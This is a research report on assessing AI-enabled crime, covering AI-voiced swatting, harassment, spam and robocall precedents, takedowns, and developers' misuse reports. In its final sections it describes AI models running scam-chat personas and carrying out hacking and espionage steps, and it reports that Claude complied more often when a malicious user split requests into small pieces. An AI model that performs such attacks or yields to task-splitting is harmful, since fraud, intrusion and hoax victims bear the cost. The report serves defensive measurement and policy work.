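|---|---|---|
| Hidden number and location | Internet telephony, spoofing | Nothing |
| Disguised voice | Older speech software | A disguise that sounds natural |
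| Repetition | One person working through a list | Many live conversations at once |
| Realism | Recorded gunshots and screams | Convincing panic, with replies that fit the questions |
| Languages | Whatever the caller speaks | Fluent calls in other languages and accents |

The last column lists possibilities, and the evidence for them is thin. Filion's calls are the most detailed case. In 2023 Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, reported on a seller called Torswats. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Alan W. Filion* (2024) later listed that name among Filion's aliases. In all but two of 35 recordings, Torswats appeared to use a synthesized voice, which could answer dispatchers almost in real time. Motherboard could not tell whether AI or another speech program produced the voice, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 524* notes that nobody has identified the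 tool. The calls show that an artificial voice can put a school into lockdown, but Filion may have typed each answer himself, so they don't establish that AI made this easier.

Reports of "computer generated" calls have the same weakness. Axios' *"Unprecedented" wave of fake threats at schools causes terror* (2023) applied the phrase to many school hoaxes, but the phrase could also mean speech software much older than today's AI.

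The more recent *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026), from the Public Safety Threat Alliance, is based on a survey of 766 people who work in emergency communications. It counts 262 encounters with AI-generated voices, which call-takers recognised by a robotic tone, flat delivery or odd phrasing. Old speech software is at least as likely to sound like this as modern AI, and a good AI voice would not, so the true number could be much lower or much higher. The report also describes a March 2026 call in which an AI voice demanded $10,000 and threatened to detonate a bomb, but it doesn't explain how anyone established that the voice was AI. The FBI's August 2026 warning on swatting does not mention AI.

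AI's role is clearer when it deceives someone who then calls the police in good faith. In November 2025, a woman in Lawrence, Kansas, received a call from her mother's number, with a voice like her mother's in the background, and reported that an armed captor was holding her mother. Police tracked the phone and stopped a car before learning that the call was an AI scam, according to Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police* (2025). NewsNation's *What is the ‘AI homeless man prank’?* describes people sending relatives AI-made images of an intruder at home, which led to calls to police in at least four states. Dispatchers would have found nothing wrong by checking these calls for a fake voice or a spoofed number, because the callers were real and frightened.

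### Measuring the cost to other people

An assessor can replace profit with five measures. The examples come from the sources above and from Campus Safety Magazine's *School Swatting Threats* (2024).

| Measure | What to count | Documented example |
|---|---|---|
| Responder hours per call | Everyone sent, multiplied by the time until they are free again | Roughly 330 to 800 for a large school response |
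| People locked down or evacuated | Number of people and how long it lasted | About 85 minutes at Villanova University in 2025 |
| Injuries and deaths | Harm by responders, including accidents | Police killed Andrew Finch in Wichita in 2017 |
| Calls per operator | All calls, including those nobody believed | More than 375 in about 17 months |
| Share recognised as false | Calls identified before armed police set out | No published rate |

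The range for responder hours comes from one security executive's estimate that a school hoax can cost $50,000 to $100,000 in police time, at $125 to $150 per person per hour. David Riedman, who runs a database of school shootings, puts the cost of a school hoax at $100,000 or more. In Washington state, 17 school threats in 2023 cost $1.3 million, or about $76,000 each. Estimates for any swatting incident, not just those at schools, are much lower. The Anti-Defamation League, a US civil rights group, puts the cost at $10,000 or more, and the researcher Lauren Shapiro puts it at $15,000 to $25,000. Much of the difference is probably due to the larger response that schools receive.

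Most of these officers would have been on duty anyway, so the bill overstates the extra public spending. The real loss is that they can't respond to other calls. The Justice Department says Filion's calls left officers and dispatchers unavailable for other emergencies, but nobody has published how many people waited longer for help as a result.

In an invented example, a caller makes 40 hoax calls. Each call takes 15 minutes of the caller's time, which the caller values at $20 an hour, and costs $1 for the phone service. Dispatchers recognise 30 of the calls as false after spending two hours of staff time on each. The other ten each bring 50 responders for three hours, at $140 an hour, and put 1,000 people into lockdown for 90 minutes. In the second column, automation cuts the cost of a call to a tenth and the caller makes ten times as many calls.

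| | By hand | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 40 | 400 |
| Cost to the caller | $240 | $240 |
| Share recognised as false | 75% | 90% |
| Full responses | 10 | 40 |
| Responder hours | 1,560 | 6,720 |
| Cost of responders' time | $218,400 | $940,800 |
| Hours that people spend in lockdown | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| Public cost per dollar the caller spends | $910 | $3,920 |

Ten times as many calls do about four times the damage, because dispatchers learn to recognise them. An assessor should report the total cost first, because the ratio in the last row can mislead. If the caller automated the work and still made only 40 calls, the ratio would rise to $9,100 while the public lost no more than before.

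Arrest also limits how many calls one person can make. If each call has a 0.5% chance of leading to arrest, the caller's chance of being arrested is 18% over 40 calls and 87% over 400. Disguising the voice lowers that risk only if investigators would otherwise use it to identify the caller. In the Louisiana investigation that NPR examined, the sheriff's office worked mainly from the phone account's email and internet addresses.

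Deaths and injuries need to be listed separately because they are rare and an average would hide them. Wichita paid $5 million to settle the lawsuit over Finch's death, as much as 50 school hoaxes would cost at $100,000 each. In 2018, a Florida officer responding to a false report shot himself in the leg.

### The dispatcher's dilemma

A dispatcher who doubts a real call may cost someone their life, while one who believes a hoax sends armed police to an innocent household. Let *p* be the probability that a report is real, *L* the harm from withholding a full response to a real emergency, and *R* the cost of a full response to a hoax. A full response is better than none when:

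*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *R*

If *L* is $10 million and *R* is $25,000, the dispatcher should send everyone whenever *p* is above about 0.25%. Suppose there are 50 hoaxes for every real report. Then *p* is about 2%, and the dispatcher should send everyone even though nearly every call is a hoax. If cheap automation raises the number of hoaxes tenfold, *p* falls to 0.2%. A centre that followed the rule mechanically would no longer send everyone, and people with real emergencies would suffer even though no swatter had targeted them.

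A quick check, such as counting the calls, can ease the dilemma by changing *p* before most of the officers arrive. Campus Safety Magazine reports that a 911 centre received more than 100 calls in the first minute of the 2021 shooting at Oxford High School in Michigan, whereas a hoax at a Nebraska high school involved one call, to a police station's front desk. A single call is strong evidence of a hoax at a crowded school but weak evidence at a private house, where a real victim may be the only person able to phone. Swatters can also call more than once, as in the Villanova hoax, which included several further calls with sounds like gunshots.

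The FBI's other warning signs include a calm or scripted manner, mispronounced local names and vague answers. The New Mexico Public Education Department's *Characteristics of Swatting Calls* (2024) adds the sound of typing as callers look up answers. AI could remove most of these signs, so a centre that relies on them may get worse at spotting hoaxes as AI voices improve. The FBI advises people to weigh the signs together and in context.

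Automatic voice detectors are a weak defense against AI-voiced hoax calls. NPR (2024) found that background noise and degraded audio, both common in emergency calls, could reduce their accuracy. One company's updated detector caught most of NPR's AI clips but also flagged more real voices as fake than it had before the update. Suppose a detector catches 95% of synthetic voices and wrongly flags 2% of real ones. Among 100,000 calls, 20 of them synthetic, it would flag 19 synthetic voices and about 2,000 real ones. Some of the synthetic voices could also belong to genuine callers who use speech software because they cannot speak.

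### Countermeasures

The most direct evidence is for warnings given before police arrive, though it consists of single cases. GPAHE heard the false report to Bucknell University as it happened and immediately told the security office it was a hoax. The Center for Internet Security says its warnings let an entertainment company avoid evacuating its public sites. Both cases depended on someone listening to the swatters' own channels, which won't help against a caller who works alone.

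Riedman recommends a smaller first response to unconfirmed reports of school shootings. Jeffrey Yarbrough, a Texas police chief, wants officers to respond the same way whether or not they suspect a hoax. A compromise is to send the nearest officers immediately while a dispatcher phones a contact at the school, and to hold the rest nearby. The delay this causes in real shootings matters as much as the police hours it saves, so a trial should measure both.

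The evidence that swatting training works is weaker than its advocates suggest. In the Public Safety Threat Alliance's survey, people at centres that trained for swatting reported more confidence, but the survey did not test whether they judged calls more accurately. Centres could test this with simulated calls, some portraying real emergencies and others hoaxes, and record how often staff believe a hoax and how often they dismiss a real emergency.

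Phone companies can close accounts, but callers can easily replace them. NPR created a working number with the provider TextNow in less than a minute. After the 2022 hoaxes, TextNow blocked all of Ethiopia, where the spring caller's internet address appeared to be, which also cut off every legitimate user there. Rules against robocalls and false caller ID may also make repeated calls harder.

Prosecution stopped Filion but has not clearly deterred others. The creator of the original Purgatory group pleaded guilty in July 2025, and a month later a group using the same name began calling universities. That group has since gone quiet, but the Center for Internet Security has seen its members taking part in similar groups.

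### Automated harassment

Harassment can fall more heavily on one person than most swatting campaigns do. Swatters targeted a Milwaukee couple more than 40 times after the husband made a mild remark about a comedian, according to Campus Safety Magazine. A count of incidents treats 40 hoaxes against one household the same as 40 hoaxes against 40 households, even though the couple must live expecting another. An assessor should therefore record the number of victims, the number of incidents per victim and how long the abuse lasts.

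AI can add to the volume of harassing messages by varying their wording, which makes them harder to filter and makes them seem to come from many people. Motherboard reported in February 2023 that someone had used an AI voice to read out the home addresses of voice actors. The useful measures of harm are how many messages get past the victim's filters, how many hours the victim spends blocking and reporting them, and whether the victim moves house, changes jobs or leaves a platform.

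The number of fabricated sexual images an operator can produce is a poor measure of harm. Puri's hardware estimates suggest that production is cheap, and one picture that reaches a victim's whole school may do more damage than 1,000 that nobody sees. An assessor should count the people depicted and the people who saw the images, and record how long platforms took to remove every copy they could find. Child victims need a separate count.

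Coordinated false reports turn an institution against the victim, as swatting does with the police. Harassers can send complaints to an employer, a child protection agency or an online platform, and AI can make 50 complaints read as if 50 people wrote them. The measure closest to the attempt success rate is the share of complaints that leads to action, such as a suspended account or an investigation. Like dispatchers, institutions have to take complaints seriously because some are true, but they usually have days to check, so they can demand more evidence.

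The public record of such harassment is even weaker than the record of swatting. The Public Safety Threat Alliance's report describes a February 2026 hoax call targeting a gaming company employee who had been swatted before, but it does not link the call to AI. There are too few documented cases to estimate how much abuse AI has added.

### Missing national counts

The United States has no complete public count of swatting. According to FedScoop, no nationwide government system tracked it until the FBI created one in May 2023. The FBI invites agencies that "wish to participate" (FBI flyer, 2023), so the totals depend on which agencies join. The Center Square's *FBI Won’t Provide Number of Swatting Call Incidents for 2024* (2025) reported that the FBI declined to release its figure for that year.

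Private counts of school hoaxes are hard to reconcile. Riedman recorded at least 723 in 2023 but only 51 in the first nine weeks of 2024. The Public Safety Threat Alliance cites more than 850 verified calls for the 2023–24 school year. Some of the difference may come from counting calls instead of schools, or from relying on news reports.

Respondents to the Alliance's own survey reported at least 1,821 swatting incidents in one year: 473 respondents reported one to five, 100 reported six to ten and 68 reported more than ten. Another 60 could not say how many they had handled. Colleagues at the same centre may have reported the same incident twice, and people with experience of swatting were probably more likely to answer. The report describes a "statistical surge", but its methods section states that the survey does not measure change over time.

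Agencies also file hoaxes under labels such as "false alarm" or "misuse of emergency lines", and 277 respondents said no central or outside body tracked their data. To find out whether AI is adding to the problem, centres would need to use the same definition of a hoax and log every suspected case, including those they recognised in time. For each case, they should record whether AI use is confirmed, suspected or unknown, and the evidence for that judgement.

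## Calibrating against spam, robocalls and rented crime tools

Attacks became much cheaper at least three times before language models existed: when bulk advertising moved from post to email, when internet telephony made calls almost free, and when criminals began renting tools from specialists. Assessors can use these precedents to test a forecast that cheaper AI attacks will lead to more attacks and proportionately more harm.

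### Spam and its 28 sales

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) reports that postal advertising cost $250 to $1,000 per thousand recipients, while a spammer could reach a million inboxes for slightly less than $80. Email was therefore at least 3,000 times cheaper per recipient, and spam volume grew in response, reaching an estimated 120 billion messages a day by 2008.

Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely), to find out how often spam worked. Storm's owners passed their orders through intermediary machines. The researchers ran eight of these and altered the orders so that links in the emails led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. They could then count visitors without sending extra spam or collecting anyone's card number.

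Over 26 days, almost 350 million emails for an online pharmacy attracted about 10,500 visitors and 28 sales, or one sale for every 12.4 million emails. The researchers counted a sale when someone reached the purchase page, so there might have been fewer completed payments. The orders would have brought in $2,731.88. The team saw about 1.5% of the Storm botnet's activity and scaled up from that to estimate that the whole pharmacy campaign earned around $7,000 a day. A security expert at IBM had been widely quoted as saying that Storm's spam made "millions and millions of dollars every day".

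Even this tiny success rate might have been profitable, depending on who paid for the sending. At the rental price, 350 million emails would have cost about $28,000, or $1,000 per sale, but a spammer on a typical commission would have kept only about $49 of each sale. For that spammer to break even, sending would have had to be 20 times cheaper. Because the campaign continued anyway, Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's owners were probably sending the spam themselves, with the wages of two or three programmers as their main cost.

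The team warned strongly against applying its success rate to other campaigns. Rates differed widely even within Storm. About one in 226,000 of its fake greeting-card emails led someone to run an unknown program, some 55 times the rate at which its pharmacy emails produced a sale.

The share of visitors who bought something, about 0.27%, may be more useful for assessing phishing. It is less than half the lowest payment rate that Heiding and colleagues borrowed from marketing for their phishing estimates. Buying pills is different from falling for a fraud, but this figure at least comes from a real criminal campaign.

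### What spam cost everyone else

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in roughly $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times as much. The ratio compares American costs with worldwide revenue, so including other countries' costs would raise it. The revenue figure relies on studies that infiltrated spammers' operations, so it doesn't independently confirm results like those from Storm.

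An assessor shouldn't estimate the harm from AI-enabled fraud by multiplying the proceeds by 100, the ratio for spam. That ratio is high because spam harms almost everyone a little and earns money from very few people. In fraud, the victim loses roughly what the criminal gains, so the assessor needs separate evidence for any further harm, such as security spending and lost time. Spam is a better comparison for hoax calls and harassment, which can do harm even if the attacker earns nothing.

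### How the limit moved to payment

Spam defences changed how spammers worked and sometimes increased the number of messages. Spammers switched to botnets when email providers blocked known senders. They also varied their wording and sent more messages once filters learned to recognise the text. A rising number of attempts can therefore mean that defences are stopping a larger share of them.

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for a better place to intervene by tracing the whole trade in spam-advertised medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months, identified the businesses behind them and placed more than 100 test orders. The 76 orders with usable payment records led to 13 banks, three of which handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the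 study.

| Resource | Supply | Difficulty of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Web hosting | Thousands of companies and millions of infected computers | Available on demand at low cost |
| Web address | About 900 accredited sellers for the main international domains | Often less than $1 each when bought in bulk |
| Bank account for card payments | Few banks willing to accept the risk | Days or weeks, plus set-up fees and deposits |

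An assessor measuring throughput looks for this same kind of shift in the limiting stage. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks the team had identified. Investigators could find a seller's new bank with a test purchase faster than the seller could open another account. In four months of further orders, the team saw only one bank it had not already found.

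Their study showed where the trade was vulnerable but did not test whether cutting off payments would work. A test came in late 2011, when a large software company began filing complaints against the accounts used to sell counterfeit copies of its products. Some sellers closed and others struggled to find new banks. Online pharmacies were more resilient. Some disguised what their card transactions were for, while others replaced branded drugs with generics so that the brands' owners had weaker grounds for complaint.

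Effective pressure on payments came well over a decade after bulk email became common. Filters protected many people in the meantime but did not make spamming unprofitable.

### Robocalls

Internet telephony lets a computer dial thousands of people and play each of them a recording. It also made caller ID numbers easy to fake, so blocking a number did little to stop the caller. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received the most complaints about illegal robocalls in the 2017 fiscal year, according to Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026).

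Under a law Congress passed in 2019, regulators required large phone companies to introduce caller-ID authentication by mid-2021. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature that indicates how confident the company is that the caller has the right to use the number. The recipient's company checks the signature before the phone rings. Some older networks can't carry the signature, and a scammer with a genuine number can still pass the check.

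Complaints about unwanted calls have fallen much more than robocalls have. The FTC received about five million complaints in fiscal 2021 and about 48% fewer in fiscal 2025. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* cites estimates from the call-blocking company YouMail that Americans received between 50 and 55 billion robocalls in each of those years. That works out to roughly 90–100 complaints per million robocalls in 2021 and about 50 in 2025, although some of the complaints concerned live callers.

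This doesn't establish that the harm halved. Phone companies may have blocked or labelled more of the dangerous calls, or people may have stopped answering unknown numbers. People may also have stopped complaining, which would lower the count without protecting anyone. The FTC notes in *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* that its counts are of unverified complaints and do not come from a consumer survey.

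Total call volume is also a poor measure of fraud because it includes lawful calls, such as appointment reminders. Telemarketing and suspected scams made up 49% of the 4.35 billion robocalls in July 2026, according to YouMail data reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026). Counting every robocall as an attempted fraud would overstate the number of attempts at least twofold.

#### AI voices and the 2024 ruling

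In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, ruled in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that existing restrictions on "artificial" voices in phone calls cover voices made with AI. The FCC's press release said the ruling made AI voices in robocalls illegal, but this overstates its effect. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a legal alert, explains that companies may still use AI voices if they follow the rules for artificial and prerecorded calls. The FCC could rule quickly because it was applying a law from 1991, but criminals who already ignore that law have little reason to stop.

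Robocalls have not surged since cloned voices became widely available. There were 48.7 billion in the 12 months to June 2026, the lowest 12-month total since November 2022, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026). Monthly volume rose slightly in July, to about its level a year earlier.

These figures are good evidence against a forecast that AI would multiply the number of robocalls, but much weaker evidence about losses. Dialling and playing a recording were already cheap, so synthetic voices removed no important limit on the number of calls. AI could make more difference after someone responds, by replacing the person who talks the victim into paying. Completed frauds could then rise even if the number of calls stayed flat.

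### Rented crime tools

Specialisation lets criminals skip the parts of an attack they can't do themselves. A spammer in about 2000 might have handled everything from sending emails to customer service. By 2011, according to Levchenko and colleagues, spammers could rent a botnet and join an affiliate programme, which supplied the online shop, took the payments and arranged delivery. The spammer only had to attract customers and typically earned 30% to 50% of each sale.

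Pay-per-install sellers infected computers and sold access to them for about $200 per thousand in Western countries and $5 to $10 per thousand in Asia. A buyer could get 10,000 computers in Asia for $50 to $100 without knowing how to break into any of them.

Renting lowers costs by spreading the cost of development across many customers. Suppose a programmer spends $50,000 on an attack tool and rents it to 500 people for $200 each. The programmer makes a $50,000 profit, and each customer pays 0.4% of the development cost. Advertised prices can still mislead an assessor, because they don't show how well the service works or what else the customer has to buy. Records from inside an operation are better evidence. *The Underground Economy of Spam* used data from many of the servers that controlled the Cutwail botnet to estimate what a spam campaign cost.

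Sharing a supplier also creates a weakness. If police shut down the tool in the example, all 500 customers lose it at once, and few of them could build their own. How long the shutdown holds them back depends on how quickly they find another supplier.

#### What takedowns achieved

The best evidence concerns booters, websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks for as little as a few tens of dollars a month. These attacks flood a website or internet connection with traffic until legitimate users can't get through. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police actions. Closing a single booter led to a significant but short-lived drop in attacks, and well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. An FBI operation in December 2018, which combined arrests with the seizure of several booters, cut attacks by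 about a third for at least ten weeks.

Cutting off payments can also hurt booter services. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that action against booters' payment systems could limit what the booters do and make it riskier for them to accept payments. This is consistent with the evidence from spam, though a booter can survive by moving to a payment method that fewer customers use.

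Ransomware groups lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Often a core team maintains the malicious software and negotiation site, while affiliates break into victims' networks and keep most of the ransom. In February 2024, police seized servers belonging to LockBit, one of the largest groups, but it had a new site running within days. Chainalysis initially estimated that ransom payments across all groups fell by 35% that year, from $1.25 billion to about $814 million. Police action probably contributed, but more victims were also refusing to pay, so an assessor can't credit the whole fall to takedowns.

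For an annual estimate, the length of the drop matters as much as its size. If attacks fall by a third for ten weeks and then return to their old level, the yearly total falls by only about 6%, so a permanent fall of 10% would prevent more attacks.

### Using the precedents in a forecast

Spam shows that an assessor can't dismiss an attack just because it almost always fails. By the break-even rule, spam at the 2008 rental price and a $49 commission needed only one sale in about 610,000 emails. Czybik and colleagues' AI-personalised phishing emails cost 3 cents each, about 375 times as much as rented spam. If a success brings in $136, as Heiding and colleagues assumed, about one email in 4,500 (0.022%) has to succeed to break even, before counting any labour. The middle estimate for the hypothetical phishing campaign, 0.19%, is more than eight times this minimum, while the low estimate, 0.012%,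 falls short of it. Personalised AI phishing could therefore be very profitable, but it would lose money at anything close to Storm's success rate.

The assessor should forecast attempts, successes and losses separately. Spam volume grew enormously while revenue stayed modest, and robocall complaints fell while the number of calls barely changed. A forecast of losses based only on message counts would have been badly wrong in both cases. For each forecast, the assessor should also name the stage that would limit the attack next and estimate how long criminals would need to get around it.

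An assessment needs a start date for each defence as well as its expected effect. Suppose a new kind of fraud causes $100 million in losses in its first year, and losses would double every year without a defence. The table shows total losses over six years if a defence, once it starts, prevents 90% of the losses in each remaining year.

| When the defence takes effect | Six-year losses |
|---|---|
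| Never | $6.3 billion |
| Start of year 5 | $1.98 billion |
| Start of year 3 | $900 million |

Even the late defence prevents more than two-thirds of the losses, so a forecast that assumes nobody will respond is likely to be far too high. But starting two years earlier saves another $1.08 billion. The precedents support assuming a delay of several years. Large phone companies introduced caller-ID authentication about four years after robocall complaints peaked, and the campaign against counterfeit software sellers came even later in the history of spam.

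### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Storm already generated a unique email for each address by filling templates with random words and subject lines. This weakens the common argument that AI will do more damage than spam because filters could recognise identical messages, whereas AI can make every message different. But Storm's changes were superficial, and a language model can write messages that share neither wording nor storyline. The German university's spam filter would have missed almost all the simulated phishing emails, which suggests that this is a real advantage.

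Varying the wording of spam doesn't hide the computers that send it. Of the roughly 41,000 computers in the Storm botnet that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a single blacklist of suspicious addresses. Of those added to the list after researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, half were added within an hour and a half. A criminal who uses AI to vary every message still needs accounts, internet addresses and links that defenders haven't yet blocked. AI helps most when a campaign is small enough for its senders to keep a good reputation, or when criminals have taken over the accounts of people the recipients trust.

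Language models have also improved spam filters. Google said in 2024 that a model trained on spam and phishing had helped Gmail block 20% more spam. This is Google's own figure, and it doesn't measure how much dangerous email still gets through. But it is enough to rule out a forecast that assumes attackers will use 2026 models against 2008 filters.

Payment may be a weaker point of control for AI-enabled fraud than it was for spam. People buying pills advertised by spam expected to use a card, and a shop that demanded an unfamiliar payment method lost customers. A fraud victim who trusts the scammer may send cryptocurrency or make a bank transfer if asked. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can still stop some of these payments, but most of the money no longer passes through two card networks. Swatting and harassment often involve no payment.

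Takedowns also work differently when the tool is an open-weight model, because police can't seize every downloaded copy. They can still go after the services criminals build around it, such as hosted chat tools, stolen accounts and laundering networks. An assessor should therefore apply the takedown evidence to those services and assume the model will remain available.

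## Reading AI developers' reports of misuse

Much of the detailed public evidence on how criminals use AI comes from the companies that make it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish reports on accounts they have banned and campaigns they have traced. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the usual process. Detection tools, outside partners or public sources point to suspicious activity, investigators work out who the user is and what they were doing, and the company bans the accounts. Google and Microsoft also investigate break-ins for customers, so they can sometimes trace what an attacker did outside the AI model.

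These reports are good evidence that an attack happened and of how the attacker used AI, but poor evidence of how common such attacks are, because nobody knows how many the developer missed.

### Extracting numbers from a case

An assessor can look in each case for the tasks AI did, the staff it replaced, the time it saved, the targets the operation reached and what the attackers gained, though few cases include all five.

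Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the most useful recent fraud case. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, using about 2.36 million messages written by Anthropic's model Claude, or roughly 169,000 a day. At 60 messages an hour for eight hours a day, that would have taken about 350 chat workers every day. The studio might never have hired that many people, so this figure measures how much work the AI did, not how many jobs it replaced.

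The studio still paid people to make live video calls and follow users on social media, which persuaded users that the apps were genuine. About one profile in four belonged to one of these workers. Users bought coins to keep messaging, but Anthropic does not report how many paid, how much they lost or what the studio spent on AI. Without those figures, an assessor can estimate the number of conversations but not the cost per success or the total loss.

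The table lists Anthropic's main cases, newest first. Anthropic (2025) covers the two from August 2025.

| Case and date of report | What AI did | Volume or speed | Known result | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating apps, September 2026 | Held conversations | 25,000 people in two weeks | Users paid to keep messaging | Number who paid, losses, AI costs |
| Theft from a software provider, September 2026 | Nearly all the work | More than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours | Data from about 200 customer organisations | Ransoms paid, failed attempts |
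| Lone political hacker, September 2026 | Scanning, writing exploits, sorting stolen data | 42 targets | Access to at least 14 | Time needed without AI |
| Attacks on AI companies, September 2026 | Reconnaissance and exploitation | About 30 companies in four days | Failed to reach an unreleased Claude model | How many of the 30 it entered |
| Espionage, November 2025 | Most of the tactical work | About 30 targets | A small number of break-ins | Human hours per target |
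| Data extortion, August 2025 | Break-ins, sorting data, ransom notes | At least 17 organisations | Demands sometimes above $500,000 | Ransoms paid |
| Ransomware seller with little skill, August 2025 | Wrote the malware | Packages priced at $400 to $1,200 | On sale to other criminals | Number of buyers and victims |

A single attack can have many victims, so reports need to be clear about which they are counting. The 200 customer organisations lost data because attackers broke into one software provider that they all used. Counting this as 200 attacks would overstate the attackers' throughput, but the harm would be understated if only the provider were counted as a victim.

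An operation's reach is also a poor measure of its results. In a separate case, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of those that Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest from real readers.

#### Time saved and steps automated

Anthropic reports that attackers completed some breaches in two to three hours and that single operators handled dozens of victims, but it does not give figures for similar attacks without AI. Its statement that such campaigns until recently would have needed many skilled people is an expert judgement. To turn it into a measurement, an assessor could ask experienced security testers how long they would need to attack the same 42 targets with ordinary tools.

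The share of steps that AI carries out can also mislead readers about how many more attacks it makes possible. In the November 2025 espionage campaign, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, executed up to 90% of the tactical steps, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. Suppose people still do ten of an attack's 100 steps, and those ten took half of the working time before automation. Automating the other 90 lets the same team run at most twice as many attacks. Anthropic says that people still choose the targets, review the results and turn stolen data into money, and these steps may be slow.

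Stolen access makes the cost of an attack harder to calculate. The political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's Claude accounts, using access keys that their owners had accidentally exposed. One of the data thieves used a victim's key for about three weeks. The developer's list price greatly overstates what these attackers paid for the model, though they still had to find or buy the keys.

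### Familiar methods and new abilities

OpenAI has mainly found that criminals add AI to methods they already use. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) gives the example of a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to make its work more efficient and less prone to error. Its *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks using ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation, translation and conversations with victims.

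OpenAI's 2026 reports fit this pattern. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes attackers combining AI with websites and social media accounts. In August, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that ran romance, investment and fake-police frauds, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers political influence campaigns and adds no evidence on fraud.

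MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that OpenAI has also said people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals use it to run them. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it enables. A criminal can send the result of one request to 10,000 people, while someone who checks a suspicious message usually protects only themselves. In addition, OpenAI can count only the criminal use it recognises.

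Google's reports are less consistent. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains to malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while running. Its February 2026 edition again emphasised productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. By May, the group was describing use on an "industrial scale". It also found what it believed was the first case of a criminal using AI to develop an exploit for an unknown flaw. The criminal planned to use the exploit widely, and Google says that finding it may have prevented the attack. According to Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026), in September Google reported more autonomous use of AI in live operations.

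The line between efficiency and new capability is less clear than the companies' summaries suggest. Anthropic writes that none of its September cases depended on an entirely novel technique, but the political hacker entered several websites through a previously undocumented WordPress flaw, and another group's automated search produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. These flaws were new, though of familiar kinds. Similarly, the man who sold ransomware in 2025 had apparently not been able to build it before, although ransomware itself already existed.

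### Whether efficiency gains are reassuring

If attackers only do familiar things faster, defenders already know what to look for. Banks can still block suspicious payments, and companies can still install fixes and require a second login check. On this reading, OpenAI's finding is good news, because defenders might have no working response to a new kind of attack.

The opposite reading is that efficiency increases the harm. A bank that can investigate 100 suspicious payments a day may not keep up with 1,000, even if its staff recognise every trick. Anthropic now leans towards this reading, arguing that cheaper attacks bring more targets within reach.

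When a developer reports that AI saved criminals time, they may have harmed more people or only done the same harm with less labor. Suppose a gang of ten people defrauds 100 victims a month, and AI halves the work per victim. The gang could dismiss five people and still defraud 100 victims, making more money while leaving the public no worse off. It could also keep all ten people and defraud 200 victims, provided it can find enough victims and receive their payments. The developer's account of how the gang used its model would look the same in either case.

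Evidence from outside the model could distinguish them:

| What to measure over time | If AI mainly saves attackers effort | If AI adds harm |
|---|---|---|
| Victims per operation | Steady, with fewer staff | Rising |
| Number of active operations | Steady | Rising as costs fall |
| Typical target | Unchanged | More small or poor targets |
| Losses by type of attack | Similar trends for all types | Faster growth where AI removed the limiting step |

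The best comparison would follow the same gangs before and after they adopted AI. Chainalysis compared different groups of scammers, but researchers could track the same payment accounts before and after their first payment to a seller of AI tools. They could also use records that police seize from scam compounds to check whether managers dismissed chat workers or gave them more victims after adopting AI.

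The second reading is more convincing, because a method's familiarity doesn't limit how many people it can hurt. But the published cases don't establish how much harm AI has added overall. To determine that, an assessor needs to know whether the work AI took over had been limiting attackers.

### What developers miss

Each company sees only how its own service is used, and the dating studio used several. It used Claude to run the AI personas, another developer's small model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to edit pictures. Either of the other developers might have seen only requests that looked harmless. Anthropic also has to rely on outside sources to learn what happened after an influence campaign launched. If better safeguards push criminals towards privately run open-weight models, reported cases could fall even if crime does not.

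Developers are more likely to catch careless operations, so the ones they miss may be better organised. One of the data thieves exposed their own server address and several credentials for their Telegram bots. By contrast, the dating studio's instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed the business behind them. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but was less consistent when the user split the work into small pieces.

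Developers choose which cases to publish, which biases their reports in another direction. Anthropic states that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel. Averaging them would give a badly inflated picture of the ordinary criminal user. Companies also benefit from appearing vigilant, and publishing a dramatic case can advertise how capable their models are.

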